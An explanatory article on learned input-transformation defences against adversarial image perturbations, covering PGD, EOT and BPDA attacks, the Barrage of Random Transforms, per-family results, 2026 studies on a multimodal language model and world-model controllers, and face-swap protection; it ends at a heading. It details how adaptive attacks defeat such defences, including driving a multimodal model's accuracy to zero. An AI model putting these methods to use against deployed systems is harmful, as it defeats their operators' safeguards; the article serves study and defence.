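# How learned input-transformation defences fare against noise, colour, blur, stylisation, compression and geometric changes

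## Six families of image change, and what a learned defence does with them

A learned input-transformation defence protects an image model, or a photograph, by changing images in a way that is partly learned from data. The change may be a blur, added noise, JPEG compression or a rotation. A search or a training run determines which changes the defence uses, how strong they are, or what exact form they take. Researchers usually report the defence's robustness as one average over many kinds of image change. The results behind that average are very uneven, and readers need to know what the kinds of change are and who applies them to interpret the results.

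These defences exist to counter adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to make a model fail. A person sees the same picture, but a classifier that had the label right now gets it wrong. Transforming the image before classifying it is an obvious remedy, since a slight blur or recompression may remove the perturbation. Engineers tried a handful of fixed transformations in 2017 and 2018, but by the time Raff, Sylvester and colleagues published *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019), the common view was that these fell short once attackers took them into account.

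A perturbation can also protect the person in the picture. Face-swapping software takes the identity from a source photograph and puts it on somebody else's face. If the owner of the photograph adds a perturbation before posting it, the swap comes out wrong. Transformations are harmful in this case, because a website that recompresses the photograph or a forger who blurs it may remove the protection.

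### Computing a perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It starts from the image, or from a random point close to it, and repeats one step:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

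Here $x^{k}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model gets more wrong. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves. The projection $\Pi$ brings any pixel that has moved more than a limit $\epsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. The attack raises the loss, but it is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

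The settings in one of the face-protection studies discussed below are typical. It sets $\epsilon$ at 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is about 13 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Its step size is 0.01, so a pixel can reach the limit in five steps. The study runs 150 steps, and the remaining ones go into finding which pixel values to raise and which to lower.

One reason to trust PGD as a test is that when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same test image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations. That seems reasonable for ordinary networks, but a defence that behaves randomly gives PGD noisy gradients and can look stronger than it is.

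The same authors put the loop inside training, a procedure that goes by the name of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds a perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that raises the model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Transformation-based defences are often compared with adversarial training.

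Computing a protective perturbation uses the same loop with a different loss. If $F(x)$ is the face swap that the software makes from source photograph $x$, the protector looks for a $\delta$ within the size limit that makes $F(x+\delta)$ as different as possible from $F(x)$.

### The six families

The grouping into families comes mainly from two studies. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) applied 33 transformations to classifier inputs. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted the collection to face protection, with 30 transformations, most of them at nine strengths. In the formulas below, $x_p$ is the value of the original image at position $p$, between 0 and 1, and $y_p$ is the value after the change. Results outside that range are clipped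 to it.

Noise adds to or replaces each pixel's value independently of its neighbours, using a fresh random draw for each pixel. Gaussian and uniform noise are additive, $y_p = x_p + n_p$, and differ only in the distribution of the random number $n_p$. Speckle noise is multiplicative. The scikit-image library defines it in *skimage.util* as $y_p = x_p + n_p x_p$, so it affects bright pixels more and leaves black ones unchanged. Salt noise sets random pixels to 1, and pepper noise sets them to 0.

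Colour-space changes work across the channels of a single pixel. An image file usually stores red, green and blue. Other coordinate systems describe the same colours differently, HSV for instance by hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness). The usual member of this family converts the pixel, adds uniform noise there, and converts back:

$$y_p = C^{-1}\left(C(x_p) + u_p\right)$$

with $C$ the conversion to HSV, LAB, XYZ or YUV. Grey mixing is the other main member. It forms a weighted sum of the channels, $w_r r + w_g g + w_b b$, with random proportions. An ordinary greyscale conversion uses fixed weights, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* has 0.2989, 0.587 and 0.114.

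Blur averages neighbours:

$$y_p = \sum_q k_q\, x_{p+q}, \qquad \sum_q k_q = 1$$

The kernel $k$ holds the weights. In a 3×3 box blur, all nine weights equal 1/9. A Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more weight, and a motion blur puts all the weight along a line. Median blur also belongs to this family, but the formula does not cover it because it takes the middle value of the neighbourhood instead of a weighted average. All of these blurs reduce fine pixel-to-pixel variation, which tends to contain much of an adversarial perturbation.

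Stylisation bends the tone or colour of the whole image by one rule, with no randomness from pixel to pixel. Brightness multiplies every value by a constant. The gamma correction in PyTorch's *adjust_gamma* is a power law, $y_p = x_p^{\gamma}$ on the 0–1 scale, which darkens mid-tones when $\gamma$ is above 1 and lightens them when it is below. Solarising inverts everything above a threshold $\tau$: $y_p = 1 - x_p$ wherever $x_p \ge \tau$. Contrast, saturation and sharpness are all blends of the image with a duller version of itself,

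$$y_p = c\,x_p + (1-c)\,a_p$$

where $a_p$ is the average grey of the whole image (contrast), the pixel's own grey value (saturation) or a slightly blurred copy (sharpness). With $c$ above 1 the blend overshoots, and the picture gains contrast, colour or crispness.

Compression discards or rounds components of the image. The simplest member reduces colour precision. With $N$ levels,

$$y_p = \lfloor N x_p \rfloor / N$$

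so that at $N = 8$ every value between 0.25 and 0.375 becomes 0.25. JPEG rounds too, but first rewrites each small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, and it is the strengths of the patterns that it rounds. The third member takes the Fourier transform of the image, which expresses the whole picture as waves, deletes components at random and transforms back.

A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced rounding with a smooth approximation that adds the cube of the remainder to the nearest whole number. The value 2.4 then becomes 2 + 0.4³ = 2.064, which is close to 2 but has a usable slope. Without such an approximation, a compression defence may look robust only because PGD had no gradient to follow.

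Geometric changes move pixels and leave their values mostly alone:

$$y_p = x_{g(p)}$$

The map $g$ gives the input position that supplies the value of output pixel $p$. A horizontal flip reverses each row. An affine change uses $g(p) = Ap + b$, with a matrix $A$ for rotation, scaling and shear and a vector $b$ for shifts. The family also includes cropping followed by resizing, and swirling around a centre. When $g(p)$ falls between pixels, the software has to interpolate, so many geometric changes also blur the image slightly.

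### Boundaries by convention

Some of the family names are misleading. In these two studies, "stylisation" means the tone and colour edits above, not neural style transfer, in which a network repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture. Other defences use neural style transfer during training. Yao and colleagues class a hue shift as stylisation and HSV noise as a colour-space change, but both involve the same steps. PyTorch implements a hue shift by converting the image to HSV, adding one constant to the hue channel across the whole image and converting back, whereas the colour-space method adds random values. HSV noise could equally well be classed as noise.

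Sharpening and blurring are the same function with different settings. In the blend formula, a factor above 1 sharpens the image and a factor of 0 returns the blurred copy. Randomly deleting Fourier components counts as compression, although it doesn't make the file smaller. Sitawarin and colleagues also list an "erase" operation, which blanks out a box of pixels, under noise. They have a seventh group, edge detection, with two filters that Yao and colleagues dropped. The grouping is still useful, but a surprising score for a family may come from one unusual member.

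A third grouping appears in many of the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 ready-made corruptions at five severities each. Their four groups are:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (another name for Poisson noise) and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
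- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG

Of the ImageNet-C groups, only noise and blur map directly onto the six families. ImageNet-C lists brightness under weather, presumably because daylight varies, but here it counts as stylisation. The digital group includes contrast (stylisation), elastic warping (geometric) and JPEG (compression), so a single "digital" score is a poor measure of performance on any of the three. ImageNet-C has no colour-space group. Its images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the Gaussian noise test includes a little compression.

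### Perturbations that survive a transformation

Plain PGD computes a perturbation for one exact image. Turn that image slightly, or photograph it from another angle, and the perturbation often stops working. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, fixed this by building the transformations into the computation. Their method is expectation over transformation (EOT):

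$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. $T$ is a distribution over transformations, and $t$ is one transformation drawn from it, such as a rotation by 12 degrees. The attacker wants the wrong label $c$, and $P(c \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the classifier gives that label after the transformation. $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ averages over draws from $T$. The side condition keeps the average distance $d$ between the original and altered images small, measured after transformation.

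The attacker can't compute that average exactly, so at each gradient step they draw some transformations at random, apply them, and follow the averaged gradient. The transformations in the original two-dimensional experiment all had the form $t(x) = Ax + b$, where $x$ now stands for the whole image as one long list of pixel values. $A$ represents rotation and rescaling, $b$ represents lightening and noise, and the attacker can easily compute gradients through both.

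Athalye and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, lightening or darkening, and Gaussian noise. Under these changes, the classifier labelled the originals correctly 70.0% of the time and the adversarial versions 0.9% of the time. It gave the adversarial versions the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. The wider the distribution $T$, the larger the perturbation generally has to be. Under a fixed size limit, adding a transformation to $T$ therefore probably makes the attack less effective against the others, and how often each one comes up starts to matter.

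For face protection the objective becomes

$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(F(t(x+\delta)),\, F(x)\right)\right]$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ the difference between two images and $p$ the rule for sampling transformations. The condition under the arg max caps the change to every single pixel at $\epsilon$. In the usual form of EOT, $p$ is uniform and every transformation is equally likely. Yao and colleagues train a network to set $p$ for each photograph, and name the result expectation over learned distribution of transformation (EOLT).

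### Three places for a learned transformation

An entry for "blur" can have opposite meanings in two tables, depending on where in the pipeline the transformation is applied.

It can sit in front of the model. The defender transforms every incoming image and passes the result to the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues make 20 copies of the input, put each through its own random string of transformations, and average the predictions:

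$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\left(f(t_i(x))\right)$$

where $f$ is the network, $\sigma$ turns its outputs into probabilities and $n$ is the number of copies. In their comparison of families, "blur" means that the defender applied blurs and nothing else, while the attacker ran PGD against the whole arrangement. So the family names what the defence applies. Other defences that sit in front of the model try to repair images that arrive already damaged, and when their designers test them on ImageNet-C the label belongs to the damage, whatever the repair consists of.

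A transformation used in training changes the images the model learns from, and the defence does not alter the input at test time. The family named in a results table is then normally the one applied to the test images. Training may have used a different family, in which case a reader needs both labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask researchers to state whether they have done so. They point to earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other blurs, so a model may still fail on changes from the same family it was trained on.

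The transformation can also be part of computing a protective perturbation, as in EOT. The protector samples blurs and crops while computing the perturbation, then publishes a photograph with only the perturbation added. In the main results of Yao and colleagues, a family name such as "blur" refers to a change somebody made to the protected photograph before the face swap. The same paper has a grid whose rows give the transformation used in computing the perturbation and whose columns give the one applied afterwards. Good results across a row mean that the row's transformation is worth using when computing the perturbation, while good results down a column mean that the column's transformation is easy to withstand.

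The two sides also swap roles. When a classifier's owner transforms the inputs, the attacker uses PGD to create the perturbation and the owner hopes the transformation will break it. When a person protects a photograph, the protector uses PGD and the forger transforms the image. A blur that reliably removes perturbations would therefore help the classifier's owner but leave the photograph unprotected. Yao and colleagues chose their 30 transformations with this in mind, looking for ones that destroy perturbations but do little harm to a clean image.

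### The scores

| Score | What it measures | Better for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of images the classifier gets right with no attack | Higher |
| Adversarial accuracy | Share it gets right under attack | Higher |
| Identity similarity | Cosine similarity between face-recognition features of the source face and of the swapped face | Lower |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | Share it gets right after a fixed corruption, with no attacker | Higher |
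| Mean corruption error (mCE) | Error on ImageNet-C relative to an old reference network, AlexNet | Lower |

Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against PGD attacks with full access to the network, and 64% against attacks prepared on a different network. Any reported figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

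Identity similarity is the cosine of two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Swapped faces never come near 1, even when the swap succeeds, so scores need to be compared with a baseline. With no protection and no transformation, the test pairs of Yao and colleagues average 0.534, and a protected photograph has to score lower than that. A low score can also have nothing to do with the protection. For example, turning the photograph upside down lowers identity similarity to about 0.07 because the swapping software can no longer use the face.

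The corruption scores measure an average case. Nobody computes an ImageNet-C corruption against a particular model; the fog and the noise are the same for every network, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a worst case made to measure. The benchmark first gives each corruption $c$ its own score. It adds up the network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by AlexNet's total:

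$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the mean of the 15 results, as a percentage, with AlexNet at 100. A standard network, ResNet-50, scores 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, with results ranging from 57 on brightness to 89 on frosted-glass blur. The 57 means that ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightened images, not that it misclassifies 57% of them. A low figure may therefore partly reflect AlexNet being especially bad at that corruption.

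## Random transformations chosen by search

The first transformation defences had hand-picked settings. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs. The three simple ones were cropping with rescaling, JPEG compression and reducing colour precision to eight levels per channel. Total variance minimisation discards about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so that ideally none of the attacker's changes reach the classifier.

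When the attacker had the network's weights but did not know that a transformation would follow, averaging the prediction over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images. The same network correctly labelled 76% of untouched images. After Guo and colleagues retrained the network on quilted images, it withstood 80 to 90% of attacks prepared on the original network. They attributed the success of quilting and total variance minimisation to their randomness and to being hard to differentiate, and recommended both properties for future defences.

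Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued that these properties mainly make the test unreliable. A defence has obfuscated gradients when its gradients don't help an attacker find damaging perturbations, even though such perturbations still exist. Where a transformation had no usable gradient, they ran the real transformation forwards and substituted a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient, a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). JPEG compression changes an image so little that the substitute can return its input unchanged. For randomness they used EOT, and for quilting and total variance minimisation they used both methods. Accuracy under the best of the five defences fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered.

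Of nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one in part. One of the six rescaled and padded the image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack across many random choices as computationally impossible, but expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. The paper also lists warning signs. If a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, or an attack with no limit on how much it changes the image still fails on some images, the attack is probably stuck and the defence is weaker than it looks.

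### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues responded with many more transformations. Their Barrage of Random Transforms randomly selects transformations from a pool of 30, applies them in random order, and passes the result to a network trained on such images. They reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of adversarial training on ImageNet. They used BPDA to get gradients for their attack, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

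Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the Barrage on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and changed only the gradients the attack used. Every attack in the table ran for 40 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy, nearly full Barrage (%) | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Mostly imitation networks, as in the original evaluation | 52.3 | 65.3 |
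| "No change" for every transformation | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| True gradient wherever one exists | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The imitation networks did worse than no imitation at all. One reason is that each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a crop on a 224-pixel image can move content much further. The errors also compound, because the attack has to pass its gradient back through several transformations in a row, and one bad approximation can ruin the whole gradient. So much of the Barrage's apparent robustness came from the weakness of the attack, and Sitawarin and colleagues recommended that later defences of this type use only differentiable transformations, which at least allow a fair test.

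Keeping the network's weights secret does not reliably protect these defences either. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including the Barrage, against attackers who could not see the weights. The attackers could train a copy of the classifier, in some tests on the defence's own outputs, and use the copy to prepare their perturbations. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

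### Searching for the best mixture

The Barrage might also have failed because its settings were poor, since its designers did not justify them. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore used a search to find the most robust defence of this kind before attacking it.

The defence has a pool of 33 transformations, 21 of which came from the Barrage. For each of the 20 copies of the image, it draws 14 types from the pool, without repeats and in random order. It applies each drawn type $\tau$ with probability $p_\tau$, at a random strength from a range set by a second number, $a_\tau$. One copy might get a rotation, then JPEG compression, then salt noise, and so on.

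With 33 types there are up to 66 numbers to choose. Trying every combination is hopeless: three candidate values for only one number per type would already give $3^{33}$ combinations, about 5.6 million billion. Following a gradient doesn't work either, because most of the transformations are not differentiable with respect to their own settings. The authors used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning something that is expensive to test. It treats the defence as an unknown function

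$$\psi : [0,1]^{K} \to [0,1]$$

that takes one setting for each of the $K$ transformations and returns the adversarial accuracy. After each trial the method updates a statistical model of $\psi$, which gives a predicted score for untried settings and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the next settings to try.

To keep the number of dimensions down, the search tuned only one number per transformation. For transformations with an adjustable strength, such as noise or an affine change, it tuned the strength $a$, and the defence always applied the transformation once drawn. A horizontal flip has no strength, so the search tuned $p$, the probability of applying the flip once drawn. A value of zero for $a$ or $p$ removes the transformation from the pool.

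Each trial trained a network on transformed images and then attacked it. To save time, training used only 20% of the Imagenette images, and the attack ran for only 100 steps on 200 images. A trial still took almost an hour, and a search of up to 160 trials took about two days on two graphics cards. The results of several searches on different subsets of the pool were used to start a new search. The transformations that had dropped to zero were then removed, and the search was run once more. Eighteen transformations were left.

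The number of types per copy, 14, was chosen through separate experiments because this kind of search handles whole numbers poorly. On CIFAR-10, longer strings generally made the classifier more robust and less accurate on clean images.

Averaging the probabilities from the 20 predictions gave the best compromise between clean accuracy and robustness, and the paper uses this method throughout. A majority vote, as in the Barrage, had poor clean accuracy, and averaging the network's raw outputs gave poor robustness.

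### From 70.8% to 6.3%

The finished defence classified 89.0% of clean Imagenette images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.8% under the baseline attack, PGD with EOT, and to 6.3% under a better attack. The better attack's gradient estimates vary less between random draws, and its optimiser copes better with the remaining noise.

The defence was the same for both figures. AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, overestimated its robustness even more, leaving accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops attacking an image after one misclassification, which makes sense for a deterministic network. With a randomised network, one misclassification may be due to chance, so the attacker does better to look for a perturbation that works on most random draws.

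| Defence | Imagenette: clean (%) | Imagenette: adversarial (%) | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-10: adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |
| Adversarial training, method of Mądry and colleagues | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| Adversarial training, TRADES variant | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |

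Random transformations did better on CIFAR-10, where they alone kept 29.9% accuracy under the stronger attack. The baseline attack had already caused most of the drop, lowering accuracy to 33.8%. The perturbation limit was half as large, at 8/255, so the results for the two datasets are not directly comparable. On both datasets, plain adversarial training did better than random transformations.

The Imagenette result is probably due in part to the number of steps an attack needs. An intermediate version of the stronger attack reduced accuracy to 80% after 50 steps, 64% after 200 and 52% after 800. The final version's results level off only after more than a thousand steps. The search, however, tested each candidate with only 100 steps, so it could easily have selected settings that slow an attack down rather than settings that stop it. The drop to 6.3% suggests that it mostly did.

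The same problem limits adversarial training on top of the transformations. At most 50 attack steps per training example were feasible, which is five times the usual number but far too few to produce strong adversarial examples. Imagenette accuracy rose by barely two points.

### One group at a time

To see which kinds of transformation mattered, Sitawarin and colleagues built seven more defences, each using transformations from a single group. The next table gives their results and the number of transformations from each group that remained after the search. The attack ran for 200 steps with 20 random draws per step and, as before, a limit of 16/255.

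| Group the defence applies | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Kept by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.9 | 8.4 | 3 of 7 |
| Compression | 83.6 | 3.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Geometric | 88.4 | 0.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Colour-space | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Blur | 97.3 | 0.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Edge detection | 97.6 | 0.0 | 2 of 2 |
| Stylisation | 98.3 | 0.0 | 4 of 4 |

Noise scores highest, followed by compression, and four groups appear useless. The paper calls this result "not very informative", because most groups score zero and the others would probably do so too if the attack ran longer.

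The zeros are a floor effect. Accuracy can't go below zero, so the table doesn't distinguish a group that barely failed from one that failed at once. Blur might have withstood 190 steps and stylisation five, or the other way round. Either a smaller perturbation limit or a record of how many steps each group withstood would have separated them.

The scores above the floor are also small. The test used 1,000 images, so 8.4% is about 84 images, and the 0.8% for geometric changes is about eight. The 8.4% for noise and the 6.3% for the full mixture do not show that noise works better alone, because the attacks were different and the one used on the single groups was much shorter than the full attack needs to be.

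The three groups that retain any robustness have the lowest clean accuracy, and among them accuracy falls as robustness rises. Noise lowers clean accuracy by 14.5 points from the undefended network's 95.4%, compression by 11.8 and geometric changes by 7.0. The authors noted that many other defences show the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Blur, edge detection and stylisation raise clean accuracy above 95.4%, perhaps because training on varied copies works as ordinary data augmentation.

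This makes the ranking hard to interpret even without the floor. Noise and blur both have adjustable strength. A strong enough blur would also lower clean accuracy by 14 points, but its adversarial accuracy at that strength is unknown. The table may partly reflect the strength of the noise rather than an advantage of noise over other kinds of change. A fair comparison would first tune every group to the same clean accuracy.

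### A group's score and what it adds to a mixture

The last column of the table shows that a group's score alone doesn't predict how many of its transformations the search kept. Stylisation and colour-space changes both score zero alone, but the search kept all four stylisation transformations (colour jitter, gamma, sharpening and solarising) and none of the eight colour-space ones. It dropped four of the seven noise transformations, although noise scored best alone, and kept both edge-detection filters, although edge detection scored zero.

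This is less strange than it looks, because a transformation can fail alone and still be useful in company. Suppose a defence has two transformations, A and B, and uses each half the time. Against A alone, the attacker finds a perturbation that cuts the probability of the correct label to 0.10. Against B alone, a different perturbation does the same. Both score zero. Now suppose that the perturbation made for A leaves the probability at 0.95 after B, and the one made for B leaves it at 0.95 after A. The mixture averages the two predictions:

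$$\frac{0.10 + 0.95}{2} = 0.525$$

The final prediction is still the correct label. The attacker needs a single perturbation that works reasonably well after both transformations, and there may not be one within the size limit.

If B is nearly a copy of A, the perturbation made for A works on both. The average is then 0.10 and B adds nothing, even if A and B each have a respectable score alone. The value of a transformation in a mixture therefore depends on how much the perturbations that defeat it differ from those that defeat the other members, which testing one group at a time cannot measure.

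The search plausibly dropped some transformations because they duplicated others. Among the noise types, it dropped Gaussian, uniform, speckle and pepper noise, and kept Poisson noise, salt noise and erasing a box. Gaussian, uniform, speckle and Poisson noise are similar, so one of them may be enough. The search also dropped box blur but kept Gaussian blur. Poisson noise and colour jitter, which includes a saturation change, may already have covered much of what the colour-space noise and grey mixing do, but this is a guess, because Sitawarin and colleagues don't give a reason for the colour-space result.

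Each copy of the image gets 14 types of transformation, all equally likely to be chosen, so a larger pool makes each type less likely to appear. A given type has a 42% chance (14/33) of being chosen from the full pool of 33 and a 78% chance (14/18) from the final pool of 18. Keeping eight colour-space changes would have made every other transformation rarer, so even a harmless transformation has a drawback if it is useless.

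Clean accuracy also matters, even though the search used only adversarial accuracy, because an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack counts as wrong under attack too. Colour-space changes had the lowest clean accuracy of the four groups that scored zero, at 94.4% compared with 98.3% for stylisation. Small losses like that can add up over a sequence of 14 transformations.

The more direct measure of a group $G$ would be the difference it makes to the whole,

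$$\Delta_G = R(\text{all groups}) - R(\text{all groups except } G)$$

where $R$ is adversarial accuracy after retraining and retuning. For seven groups that means seven more searches, which at two days or more each is feasible but slow. It would also run into the floor again. The full mixture scores 6.3% against the strong attack, so removing a group can lower the score by 6.3 points at most, and differences between groups would be smaller still. CIFAR-10, with 29.9%, would be a better place to try it.

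The list of 18 isn't solid evidence either. The search had at most 160 trials for up to 33 dimensions, and it scored each trial on 200 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a score from 200 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so settings a few points apart are hard to distinguish. The paper calls the result an approximate solution. A second search might well keep a colour-space change or drop an edge filter. The search kept all four transformations in one group and none of the eight in another, which probably isn't pure chance, but this split only applies to this pool and this network under a 100-step attack. When Yao and colleagues later reused most of the pool for protective perturbations, they had to measure the families again.

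### Where such defences stand in 2026

Work from 2026 has mostly moved away from classifiers and returned to simple transformations. It is useful mainly because it distinguishes attackers who know about the defence from those who don't.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested noise on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions for them. Its image encoder, CLIP, has no adversarial training. Without a defence, a strong attack with a limit of 8/255 reduces LLaVA's accuracy on questions from 54.6% to 0%. The same attack reduces its average caption score from 100.3 to 1.1 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

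Adding uniform or Gaussian noise to the image before the model receives it restored scores to levels "comparable with robust models" and hardly changed clean performance. This is a large recovery for a defence that needs almost no extra computation. However, "comparable" is imprecise, because the adversarially trained encoders in the same study average from 7 to 44 on captions under this attack.

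The effect was traced to the image encoder. The feature vectors of an attacked image and its clean original have a cosine similarity of 0.53, which rises to 0.71 with enough noise on the attacked image. The same noise changes the features of clean images much less. The perturbation seems to push the image into a region where its features are unstable, and the noise seems to move it partway back. In the adversarially trained version, the similarity is already about 0.95 without noise, so there is little left to repair.

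The defence's benefit depends on how much the attacker knows. Malik and colleagues call their setting black-box, but the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The attacker does not know what the user does to the image at inference, a setting Guo and colleagues called gray-box. Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that there will be noise and uses EOT to average over it, and the defence still helped a lot. They report that the gains do not hold against attackers with full knowledge who adapt to the defence.

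That pattern also appeared on Imagenette, where accuracy was 70.8% under EOT alone and 6.3% under a better attack. Surviving an EOT attack is better evidence of robustness than surviving an attack that ignores the defence, but it isn't enough to call a randomised defence robust. Malik and colleagues sensibly recommend noise only as a practical measure against less informed attackers.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked at a different kind of model. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change, and a controller built on it uses those predictions to choose actions. The study covers four such controllers on simulated robot and movement tasks, with attacks on the camera images. On eight of the tasks the authors tried JPEG compression, median filtering (a blur) and Gaussian noise as defences. They scored each by the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

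$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the defence restores clean performance, and 0 means it does nothing. Suppose a controller scores 900 without an attack, 300 under attack and 600 under attack with the defence. Recovery is then 0.5. If the attacker adapts to the defence and the score drops to 360, recovery falls to 0.1. The paper calls this difference, here 0.4, the adaptive gap.

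JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most when the attacker was unaware of the defence, but they also had the larger gaps once the attacker took them into account. This makes sense because both are deterministic and an attacker can model them accurately. Gaussian noise had a smaller gap, but it recovered little to begin with and sometimes made performance worse. Its small gap is another floor effect rather than a sign of strength, because there was almost no recovery to lose. Zhang and colleagues make the same point.

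The study's adaptive attacks use BPDA and EOT, the same general approach that led to overestimates of the Barrage's robustness. For the noise defence in particular, a better attack might leave less recovery than the study reports.

Noise worked well as a defence for a captioning model and badly for a controller, probably in large part because the tasks differ. A caption needs the gist of a picture, which survives a good deal of noise, whereas a controller may need the exact angle of a thin pole. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of their eight tasks, recovery was highest for sliding a plate, where the plate, table and goal remain recognisable after compression or smoothing. It was lowest for balancing a pole on a cart, where the same smoothing can blur away the features the controller relies on. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation and did not test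 it separately, but it fits with the average over tasks being a poor guide to any one of them.

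## Protecting a face against one transformation at a time

A protective perturbation has to still work after any changes made to the photograph between posting and face-swapping, and how likely it is to do so depends heavily on the kind of change.

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *SimSwap*, introduced the face swapper used in the main experiment below, and published its code. As *NullSwap* (2025), a later study of face protection, explains, SimSwap reduces the source photograph to an identity vector, a list of numbers describing whose face it is. It inserts that identity into the target picture by adaptive instance normalisation:

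$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h, v) = \sigma_v\,\frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \mu_v$$

Here $h$ is one channel of the target picture's features, with mean $\mu(h)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(h)$. The network replaces these with $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$, which it computes from the identity vector $v$. The source photograph affects the result only through $v$, so the perturbation has to push $v$ away from the person's real identity.

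### The protector and the forger

Yao and colleagues give the protector full access to the face swapper, including its weights, because PGD needs gradients. This is realistic if the software's code is public and the protector correctly guesses which software the forger will use. They also define two sets of transformations. The protector uses those in $S_p$ when computing the perturbation, and the photograph later undergoes those in $S_t$. The two sets are identical if the protector knows exactly what the forger will do, and otherwise they may overlap only in part.

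Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, set out a harsher version for a related problem, in which somebody trains the image generator Stable Diffusion on another person's photographs. The person protecting the photographs doesn't know the training method and can do nothing about photographs that are already public. The second limit is probably worse for face swapping, because SimSwap needs only one source photograph and can use an old, unprotected one.

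In the robustness tests of *Beauty and the Beast* (2026), a recent face-swap defence, $S_t$ contains only Gaussian blur and JPEG.

### How ordinary handling removes the protection

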